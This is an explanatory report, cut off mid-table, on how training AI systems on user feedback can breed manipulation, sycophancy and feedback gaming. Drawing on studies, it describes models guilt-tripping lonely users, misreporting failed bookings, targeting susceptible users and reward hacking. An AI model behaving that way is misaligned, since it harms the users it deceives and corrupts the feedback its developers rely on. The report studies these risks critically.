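# Manipulation that emerges when AI systems are optimized against user feedback

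## How user feedback becomes a training signal

Chatbots, video feeds and other AI products record how people respond to them, including what they click, which answers they give a thumbs up, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day. Companies use these records to improve the products. But a system adjusted to get good responses may also end up influencing people in ways nobody asked for, a possibility researchers have studied in recommender systems and more recently in chatbots. It may flatter people, mislead them, or pressure those who are easiest to sway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to multiple studies finding that products optimized for engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. It is harder to determine whether the optimization itself produces such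 harms, and doing so requires some understanding of how users' reactions change a model's behaviour.

### The training loop

During pre-training, a large language model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text but isn't yet a chatbot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pre-trained Llama model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name and then continues with fragments of web pages about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has had further training answers in two sentences and stops.

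This further training is usually called post-training, and the part that draws on people's opinions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the standard recipe, developers first fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human judgements about which of the model's own answers are better. Finally, in the reinforcement learning step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, each answer gets a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many batches. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in much the same terms, and adds that the score combines several reward signals, whose relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. The rule by which a system chooses its outputs is called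 its policy. For a chatbot, the policy is the model with its current weights.

People can't score every answer in a loop like this, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would have said. It is usually a language model too, altered so that it outputs a single number. The classic training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred, and the classic formula linking scores to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

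P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers A. The chance rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. But users of a product seldom compare two answers side by side, so the only data may be whether they pressed a feedback button. A developer can use this data to train the reward model to estimate the probability that an answer will get a positive reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues did this at Meta with heart emojis (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

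In the last step the policy changes so as to raise the reward model's score, usually minus a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The quantity to maximize is the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their outputs are, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty exists because the score is only a proxy. If training pushes hard enough, the score can go on rising after the quality that developers wanted it to track has stopped improving, a failure that Lambert discusses as over-optimization. "Optimization pressure" is a loose term for how strongly the process favours outputs that score higher. A small β means more of it.

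Some post-training uses no human opinion. When a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, the model may still find loopholes, but there is no rater to flatter. The manipulation described in this report requires a person, or a model of a person, to score the output.

### Annotators and users

RLHF traditionally relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines and usually have no stake in the conversations they judge. Their work is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs around a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes more than ten dollars. Feedback from users costs the company nothing and keeps arriving. Han and colleagues list several kinds, including thumbs up and down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user returns the following day.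 Most messages never get an explicit rating, but a popular product handles so many that it still collects plenty of ratings.

There are decent reasons to train on user feedback. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators are poor substitutes for real users, whose goals and values often differ from theirs, and that optimizing for annotators' ratings means optimizing for the researchers' idea of a good answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that user satisfaction and engagement are closely tied to how companies make money, and that feedback from individuals could let a system adapt to each of them.

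But users are also in a worse position to judge than annotators, who read a conversation from the outside with guidelines at hand. A user is taking part in the conversation, may be upset or badly want to hear that a plan is good, and often rates the answer long before its consequences arrive. Users also can't see everything the system does on their behalf, such as whether a booking really went through. Williams and colleagues call a user "gameable" if a system can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means. Most people are probably gameable in some situations, at least where they can't check what they are told.

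The other difference is that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so training can only reward tricks that work on raters in general. With user feedback, the conversation contains the rater's worries, opinions and way of talking, and the product may also keep a memory of earlier conversations. Training can then tie a behaviour to cues about the person, so that the model answers soberly when someone sounds independent and indulgently when someone sounds reliant on it. Williams and colleagues see this difference in information as the main reason annotator feedback is harder to game. They allow for an exception when annotators chat with the model themselves and so reveal something about who they are. They also expect many of their conclusions to apply to paid raters, who are fallible too.

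### Training and selection

Feedback can shape what users get without entering the training loop. A company can build several versions of a model, run an A/B test (a live experiment that randomly gives users different versions and compares their behaviour), and ship the version with the best results. This kind of selection often works alongside training. For instance, OpenAI both trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and consulted A/B tests before releasing its April 2025 update of GPT‑4o.

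An invented example shows how selection alone can favour manipulation. A company has three versions of a companion chatbot, none of them trained on any user signal. With version A, 50% of users come back the next day. Version B gives somewhat better answers, and 51% come back. Version C is the same as A except for a quirk picked up from its pre-training text: when a user who sounds lonely says good night, it replies that it will be sad and alone until they return. Suppose 5% of users are lonely and the quirk raises their return rate from 50% to 90%. The overall rate for version C is then 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 90% = 52%. Although no training step rewarded the guilt-tripping, version C has the highest return rate. The staff see a gain of two percentage points over version A, so the company ships version C and builds the next round of candidates from it.

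Choosing one of three existing versions of a system applies far less pressure than a training run that scores a great many answers, and an elaborate strategy is unlikely to appear by luck in one of the three. But the pressure adds up over repeated rounds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that even if nobody uses reinforcement learning on a recommender system, the outer loop of training, retraining and tuning might push it towards whatever long-term manipulative strategies most increase profits. This seems right in principle, though it's hard to tell from outside a company how strong the push is.

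### What counts as manipulation

Calling version C manipulative requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), offers a useful starting point. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the case survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that leaves the person with a false belief. Coercion, which removes options, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are separate categories.

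Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. Version C's good-night message fits this definition because it works through guilt and gives the user no reason to think that another evening with the chatbot would be well spent.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. A user who is not persuaded by the good-night message and logs off has suffered process harm but not outcome harm, and an experiment can easily measure one while missing the other.

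Carroll and colleagues review earlier definitions of manipulation and find four elements, all of which cause difficulties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour, roughly, if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to learn it. Manipulation can also appear without an incentive, because novels and web pages contain many examples of it and a model that imitates such text can reproduce them.

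Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about inner experience. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include a harmful message that a system produced once, at random.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is likely a prerequisite for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether what is hidden has to be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that a machine produced the message. As a case to judge, he describes a digital health assistant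 that looks at a user's purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a meal. This pressure is overt, so anyone who calls it manipulation has to give covertness less weight than Carroll and colleagues do.

Harm is difficult to assess because it requires a comparison. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would on balance have been better off without it. For a recommender system, this means estimating how someone's tastes and opinions would have developed with no recommender, or with a different one, and then deciding which result is better. People change anyway, often for good reasons, and judgements about which changes are bad quickly become political.

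### Manipulation that nobody intended

Training on user feedback can make a model manipulative even if no designer intends it. The model produces varied answers, some of which flatter or mislead. If users rate those answers higher, the next update makes similar ones more likely. A thumbs up adds the same amount to the score whether the advice was good or the user merely liked hearing it.

Some would say that "manipulation" is then the wrong word for this influence, even if it is perhaps harmful. According to Cardiff University's philosophical essay *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), most philosophers working on the topic think that a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something, while showing too little concern for the target as an agent. Algorithms don't seem to have intentions, and the engineers in these cases had no manipulative ones. The definition that Akbulut and colleagues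 use includes the word "deliberately", so on a strict reading it also requires intention. Without that requirement, far too many things could count as manipulation. In the essay's example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his ex-partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has changed his desires without going through his reasoning, but the stranger has plainly not manipulated him.

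The essay adds a condition. A behaviour counts as manipulation only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning helps explain why the behaviour exists. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. An imagined Instagram algorithm that shows users extremist videos because visceral reactions keep them scrolling does meet it, since the effect on viewers explains the recommendations, even if its engineer only meant to match people with things they already liked. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) reaches a similar position using the word "non-accidental". YouTube's recommender influences people non-accidentally because of what it optimizes for, whatever anyone at the company intended. Klenk adds that the choice of definition determines which cases researchers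 notice and what designers try to prevent. A definition that required an intention to trick would exclude this whole class of cases.

The added condition suits feedback optimization, since training and selection both keep a behaviour because of its effect on ratings or usage. It fits pure imitation less comfortably. Version C's guilt-tripping was arguably an accident when it first appeared, left over from pre-training text, and became manipulation once the A/B test kept it for its effect on lonely users. It sounds odd that the same behaviour could become manipulation later, but the change marks the step at which the company could have done something about it. The misnomer view is most persuasive on the question of blame, though the two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Carroll and colleagues speak of manipulation by systems but insist that designers remain responsible for it.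 They also note that market manipulation must be intentional under US law but not under UK law.

### Feedback gaming and sycophancy

Feedback gaming means getting good feedback by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it instead of serving them well. The term describes how a system got its rating, whereas manipulation describes how the influence works on the person, so the two overlap only partly. A booking assistant that claims a failed reservation went through, and gets a thumbs up for it, has done both. A chatbot that frightens people into buying insurance on its operator's instructions is manipulating them but not gaming feedback. One of Meta's experimental models began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted heart emojis. This was harmless gaming of a sort, and it would be a stretch to call it manipulation.

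Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. Compliments are a mild form, but OpenAI used the word for a model that also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a model learns sycophancy because users or raters reward it, the behaviour is a form of feedback gaming. Williams and colleagues place it at the milder end of a range that extends to deception and targeted manipulation. Some sycophancy may instead come from the text that models learn from, in which people often flatter each other. Williams and colleagues say it remains somewhat unclear how much comes from reinforcement learning and how much was there before.

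Sycophantic answers are only sometimes manipulative. Giving a pep talk to a user who asked for one isn't manipulative, because the user knows what they are getting. But if a user asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and the system calls it brilliant because people like hearing that, it is using the user's wish for approval to undermine their judgement.

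## What studies of fixed, prompted models measure and what they miss

Researchers can test whether a chatbot can manipulate people by having paid participants talk to it and measuring what they believe and do afterwards. In these experiments, the model's weights usually stay fixed, and the researchers vary its behaviour only through the system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation begins. Akbulut and colleagues ran an unusually large study of this kind on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the manipulation results in that model's published documentation are based on the same methods.

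### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-work platforms (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). In each country they ran one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health, and randomly gave each participant one of three treatments. Some talked to an explicitly steered model, whose prompt contained a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model whose prompt contained the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and forbade inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. The rest only read static cards, which also favoured one side.

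All participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100. Those given a chatbot then had at least five exchanges with it. Afterwards everyone marked their position again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. A British participant in the policy experiment might discuss live facial recognition by the police, then be able to sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. Finance participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could stake an extra bonus on their choice. Health participants compared a stronger supplement with a gentler one and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

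To measure how the model tried to influence people, the researchers had another language model check its responses, only in the policy conversations, for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the explicitly steered model's responses and in 8.8% of those from the model with only a covert goal. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline ones.

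The two chatbots differed much less in their effects on people. The table shows the percentage of eligible participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" applies to people who started neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme. "Switched" applies to people who started on the other side.

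| Outcome | Static cards | Covert goal only | Explicitly steered | Significant difference between the chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
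| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In the policy experiments, the explicitly steered model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often, yet had no detectable advantage on any of the four outcomes, possibly because some of the techniques don't work. Participants were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. But these are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting. The outcomes also count people persuaded by a good argument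 the same as people the model frightened, so 46% is not a rate of successful manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues list several limits. An online experiment is a long way from everyday life, and theirs involved no real harm. They tested text conversations with individuals, which leaves out voice, video and effects on whole groups. They didn't test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, or conversations about mental health, companionship and romance. They also warn against carrying results from one setting to another, since the effects varied by subject and by country. (Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference.)

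More experiments of the same type could address most of these limits, for instance by recruiting different people or testing a companion chatbot. But the model would still not be trained on participants' reactions.

### Incentives written into a prompt

Researchers can try to approximate the effects of training by telling a model about an incentive. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six simulated environments, using other models or scripts in place of people. They varied how far the instructions permitted manipulation, how large the incentive was, and how useful manipulation would be for the model's success.

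In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so an agent benefits from exaggerating unless a penalty outweighs the gain. When the penalty was high enough to make lying a clear loss, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. In four other environments, the incentive only restated a goal in words. For example, a model sorting someone's email was told that messages on a certain topic counted against its performance metric. The average response to a larger incentive in these environments was between 0.010 and 0.079 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.250 in the bargaining game. The researchers conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough to make a model act on it, and that changing behaviour requires changes to the reward signal or the structure of the task. That is probably a bit too strong,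 since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 both scored around 0.2 on the email task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that mentioning user satisfaction in a prompt has the same effect as training a model on it.

Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the first five environments, the average rank correlation was 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative as a salesperson. Rankings of only six models are noisy, but these show little sign of a general tendency to manipulate that a single test could detect, even in models whose weights never change.

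In a second benchmark, *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models hold four-turn conversations in 1,000 scenarios, with GPT‑4o playing the user. In an additional experiment, they put something like an engagement target into the prompt, telling two of the models to prioritise outcomes such as steering the user towards an option, keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek‑V3.2 changed its tactics, with its scores on 0-to-10 scales rising by 0.70 for fostering dependency and 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and falling by 0.47 for fabrication. With GPT‑5.4, the simulated user's resistance to influence barely changed.

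Yue and colleagues measured how GPT‑5.4 reacts when someone tells it to keep people talking. Its earlier training may well have taught it to resist such requests, but training on session length involves no request to resist. The algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever kept people talking. The results therefore don't show that GPT‑5.4 could safely be trained on session length.

### From one policy to the next

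An experiment with a fixed model estimates how one policy, under prompts the researchers chose, affects one group of participants. Adding participants makes the estimate more precise, but it still describes only the policy that was tested. Optimizing the model against user feedback produces a new policy that can behave very differently.

Suppose that in every conversation a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using some manipulative strategy. The chance that the strategy never appears in 3,000 conversations is

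(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 74%.

The Gemini study had around 3,400 participants in each chatbot condition, with all countries and topics combined, so 3,000 is a realistic size for a large experiment. Researchers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the strategy at least once, and a single case would not visibly change average outcomes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the general problem that small tests can miss rare behaviour. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response among n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Typical tests use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. But a test can still help predict behaviour it never produced. Jones and colleagues estimated the small probabilities for individual queries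 and extrapolated from the highest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts cover more queries to the same model, but they don't apply to a retrained version of it.

To see what retraining could do, recall that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward r minus β times the divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that does this perfectly is

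π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of a response y, include a multiplier λ for the requirement that all probabilities sum to one, and set the result to zero:

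r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the formula. Statistical physicists have long known this exponential form as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If one response scores β higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e (about 2.7). Suppose the rare strategy scores 10β higher than all other responses, which score equally. Its odds before training are 1 to 9,999. Training multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which brings them to roughly 2.2 to 1, so a strategy that probably never appeared in the experiment now appears in 69% of conversations.

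| Reward advantage of the strategy | Share of conversations after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 2β | 0.07% |
| 5β | 1.5% |
| 8β | 23% |
| 10β | 69% |
| 12β | 94% |

Whether an advantage of ten times β is large depends on β. If β is 0.1, the advantage is one point of reward-model score, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a clear but not overwhelming preference of 73%.

The change increases the policy's reward by about 6.9β and incurs a penalty of about 5.7β for drifting, so it is a net gain even after the penalty.

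The 69% depends on assumptions that real training won't fully meet, most obviously that training finds the optimum. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the exponential formula an idealized form of this kind of reinforcement learning, and standard algorithms only approximate it. These algorithms also learn only from responses the model produces, so they can't reward a strategy that is never sampled. A training run with 3,000 sampled conversations would have the same 74% chance of missing the strategy as the experiment did. Large runs sample far more than that, and a model might also reach an extreme strategy through milder versions that each earn a little more reward, but neither guarantees that training will find it.

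The result also depends on which other responses score highly. If 1% of the original model's responses are excellent and have the same advantage of ten times β, they take up nearly all the probability, and the manipulative strategy ends up in about 1% of conversations. That is still a hundredfold increase, but much smaller than it would be without the excellent responses. Good alternatives therefore offer some protection, provided that the feedback rewards them as highly as it rewards manipulation.

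The calculation also assumes that the strategy was equally likely in every conversation, but the formula applies separately to each context. Suppose instead that the strategy had a 10% chance of appearing in one conversation in 1,000 and no chance elsewhere. The overall rate would again be 1 in 10,000. Training could then raise it only to about 0.1% of all conversations, which is lower than if the strategy had been equally likely everywhere. But the strategy would become almost certain in the affected conversations, leaving the people in them considerably worse off.

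Finally, the calculation assumes the reward advantage, so it can't show that users' feedback favours manipulation, or by how much. Even for sycophancy, which is comparatively well studied, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence for amplification as mostly observational and says it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

### What past training leaves behind

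Experiments on fixed models can still detect manipulation that the models learned in training. Models released to the public have usually been through post-training, often with human preferences or user feedback. The Gemini study offers some support for this view, since 8.8% of responses contained manipulative techniques without any instruction to use them. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants in which the model's only task was to help someone reach a decision, and the judge still found manipulative techniques in 1.9% of responses.

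A study of a fixed model can detect learned manipulation, but only if the conversation contains the cues that trigger it. A strategy learned from lonely users of a companion app may depend on signs of loneliness, late-night messages or memories of earlier conversations. Crowd-workers discussing high-speed rail with a chatbot they have never used before provide few of these cues.

A study's average result can hide the effect of manipulation on susceptible people, even when they take part. In experiments with simulated users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that a model could learn to target the 2% of users who were gameable. Suppose 2% of the participants in a persuasion study are similarly susceptible, and manipulation makes them 40 percentage points more likely to switch sides. The overall switching rate would rise by only 0.8 points, and even a gap of around three points between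 the two chatbots in the Gemini policy experiments wasn't statistically significant. Researchers could recruit susceptible people and analyse them separately, but they would need to know in advance who is susceptible and to what.

### Explicit instructions as a worst case

Another defence of prompted studies is that they are designed to find the worst case. If researchers tell a model to manipulate people and it has little effect, one might expect training on thumbs-up ratings to produce even less. This is reasonable as far as ability goes, because a model that can't write a convincing guilt trip when asked is unlikely to write one by accident, at least until training improves its skills.

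The instructions in the Gemini study covered only techniques that researchers had thought of. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, but they were associated with less change in belief. Training that rewarded the model for changing beliefs would presumably eliminate these appeals and reinforce whatever worked, including techniques the researchers hadn't thought of. Training might also reward something other than belief change. Meta's model learned its affectionate sign-off from heart emojis, and it's hard to imagine a researcher including that sign-off in a prompt designed to bring out a model's most manipulative behaviour.

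The explicit condition did not test the most manipulative behavior that prompting could produce. Akbulut and colleagues say they could instruct the model more adversarially with simulated participants than was acceptable with real ones. In the simulated conversations, 64.5% of explicitly steered responses contained manipulative techniques, about twice the rate with humans, though the researchers think the likely reason is that real and simulated participants behave differently. Ethics will always, and rightly, limit this type of experiment, so a reassuring result with human participants does not set an upper bound on manipulation.

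### Results that expire

A developer could improve the experiment by repeating it for each new version of a model, so that it covers whatever the latest round of training changed. Behaviour can shift quickly between versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI data to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Between GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An earlier release, GPT‑5.1, had introduced a new form of reward hacking (earning reward in an unintended way) that the team calls "calculator hacking".

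The same researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. This addresses the problem of missing cues better than a laboratory task can, since the conversations come from people using the model for their own reasons. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT‑5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 cases per 100,000 but occurred in 35.2, mainly because the test environment didn't match the product closely enough. Because the method samples a single reply, it can't measure whether a user ends up with a false belief or comes back the next day out of guilt.

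A study of a fixed model cannot observe manipulation that the model learns from feedback after the study, because no participant talks to the resulting policy. The study may easily miss manipulation the model has already learned, but can find this behaviour if it includes the right people and situations, runs enough conversations and measures the right thing.

Even if a study of a fixed model finds manipulation, it doesn't show what caused it. The 8.8% in the Gemini study could reflect the covert goal in the prompt, habits from pre-training text, annotators' preferences, users' feedback or mistakes by the judging model. To separate feedback from the other causes, researchers would have to test the same model before and after feedback training, with the same prompts and similar participants. In some persuasion studies, researchers trained their own models and then tested them on people, which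 is closer to this design.

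## Why optimizing for feedback rewards influencing the person who gives it

Training makes a rare strategy common only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Strategies that influence the person giving the feedback can be expected to do this, because a rating depends on more than the answer. It also depends on the person's mood, beliefs and wishes, and on how much of the system's work they can see. A system that can change any of these can raise its score without improving its answers.

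### The user as part of the environment

Researchers often draw this problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. In one path, the chatbot's reply affects the user's state of mind, which affects the feedback that sets the reward. In another, the reply affects the feedback through how useful it was. Developers want training to raise the reward by making replies more useful, but the reward is a single number that doesn't show which path raised it.

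Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to study agents that interfere with the process producing their reward. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

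R = w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward weights are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But two tiles in the grid hold these weights, and stepping on a tile switches its weight between 1 and −1. A standard reinforcement learning agent does best by setting both weights to 1 and collecting everything. When people supply the reward, their standards determine it, as the weights do in the grid, and a system can change those standards by changing the people.

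An agent can also leave the standards unchanged and tamper with the information they are applied to. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug so that it appears to have reached its destination. A chatbot could tamper with a user's standards by talking them into expecting less from a travel booking, or with their information by letting them believe that a failed booking went through.

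*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) applies the same analysis to an algorithm that selects posts to maximize clicks. The algorithm may have an incentive to control users' opinions because posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks. Breaking either link removes the incentive. For example, designers could reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing the real opinions would not increase the reward. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), such an algorithm would still deliver content that people want. But developers usually build user models from past clicks, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the predictions then still depend on how people react to recommendations, so the reward is not fully separated from the algorithm's influence on users.

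An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, so Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. Researchers have to measure whether flattery raises ratings, and by how much.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Even a strong incentive has no effect on a system if the payoff doesn't affect training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy rises if it gets better at predicting, but also if its users become easier to predict, because the unpredictable ones leave or those who stay develop narrower interests. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such shifts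 can be good, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

An incentive is called revealed if the algorithm would learn the rewarded behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. For example, a recommender might gain a lot by driving away unpredictable users, but if it learns only from immediate clicks, the incentive stays hidden because the gain comes later.

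Krueger and colleagues built tests simple enough that any revealed incentive should show up in behaviour. One of them is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. An algorithm that optimizes only the current reward should defect, and agents given ordinary training nearly always did.

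The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though each agent's own training still counted only the current reward. Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now to put the environment in a better state later, as a recommender does when it spends a few weeks reshaping its users' tastes.

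Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed without any population. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5, which made cooperation look better. A developer who sets the horizon to a single step may therefore still get behaviour that gives up immediate reward for future reward.

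These environments were built to contain the incentive, as was the toy news recommender in which population-based training increased the drift in users' interests. They show that changing the training procedure can change the behaviour while the stated objective stays the same, but they can't show how strong such incentives are in a real product. An A/B test that selects for return visits plays the same role as the replacement step in population-based training, so it can reward slow effects on users even if the developer trains the chatbot only on ratings of single replies.

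### Whose preferences should count

A better objective might seem to be the obvious remedy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for one and didn't find it. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The reward function R never changes. Their extension adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgements. An action can change θ as well as s, so the probabilities take the form

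T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and every θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth zero, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his scores as he gives them will convert him. Bob's original self would always want the system to leave him alone, while his converted self would always want the conspiracy theories. They call this normative ambiguity: no policy is best by both standards, so the designers have to choose which one to use.

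Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The system can lock in old preferences or lead the person somewhere they hate |
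| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting one step only | Influence that pays immediately survives, and the system is less capable |
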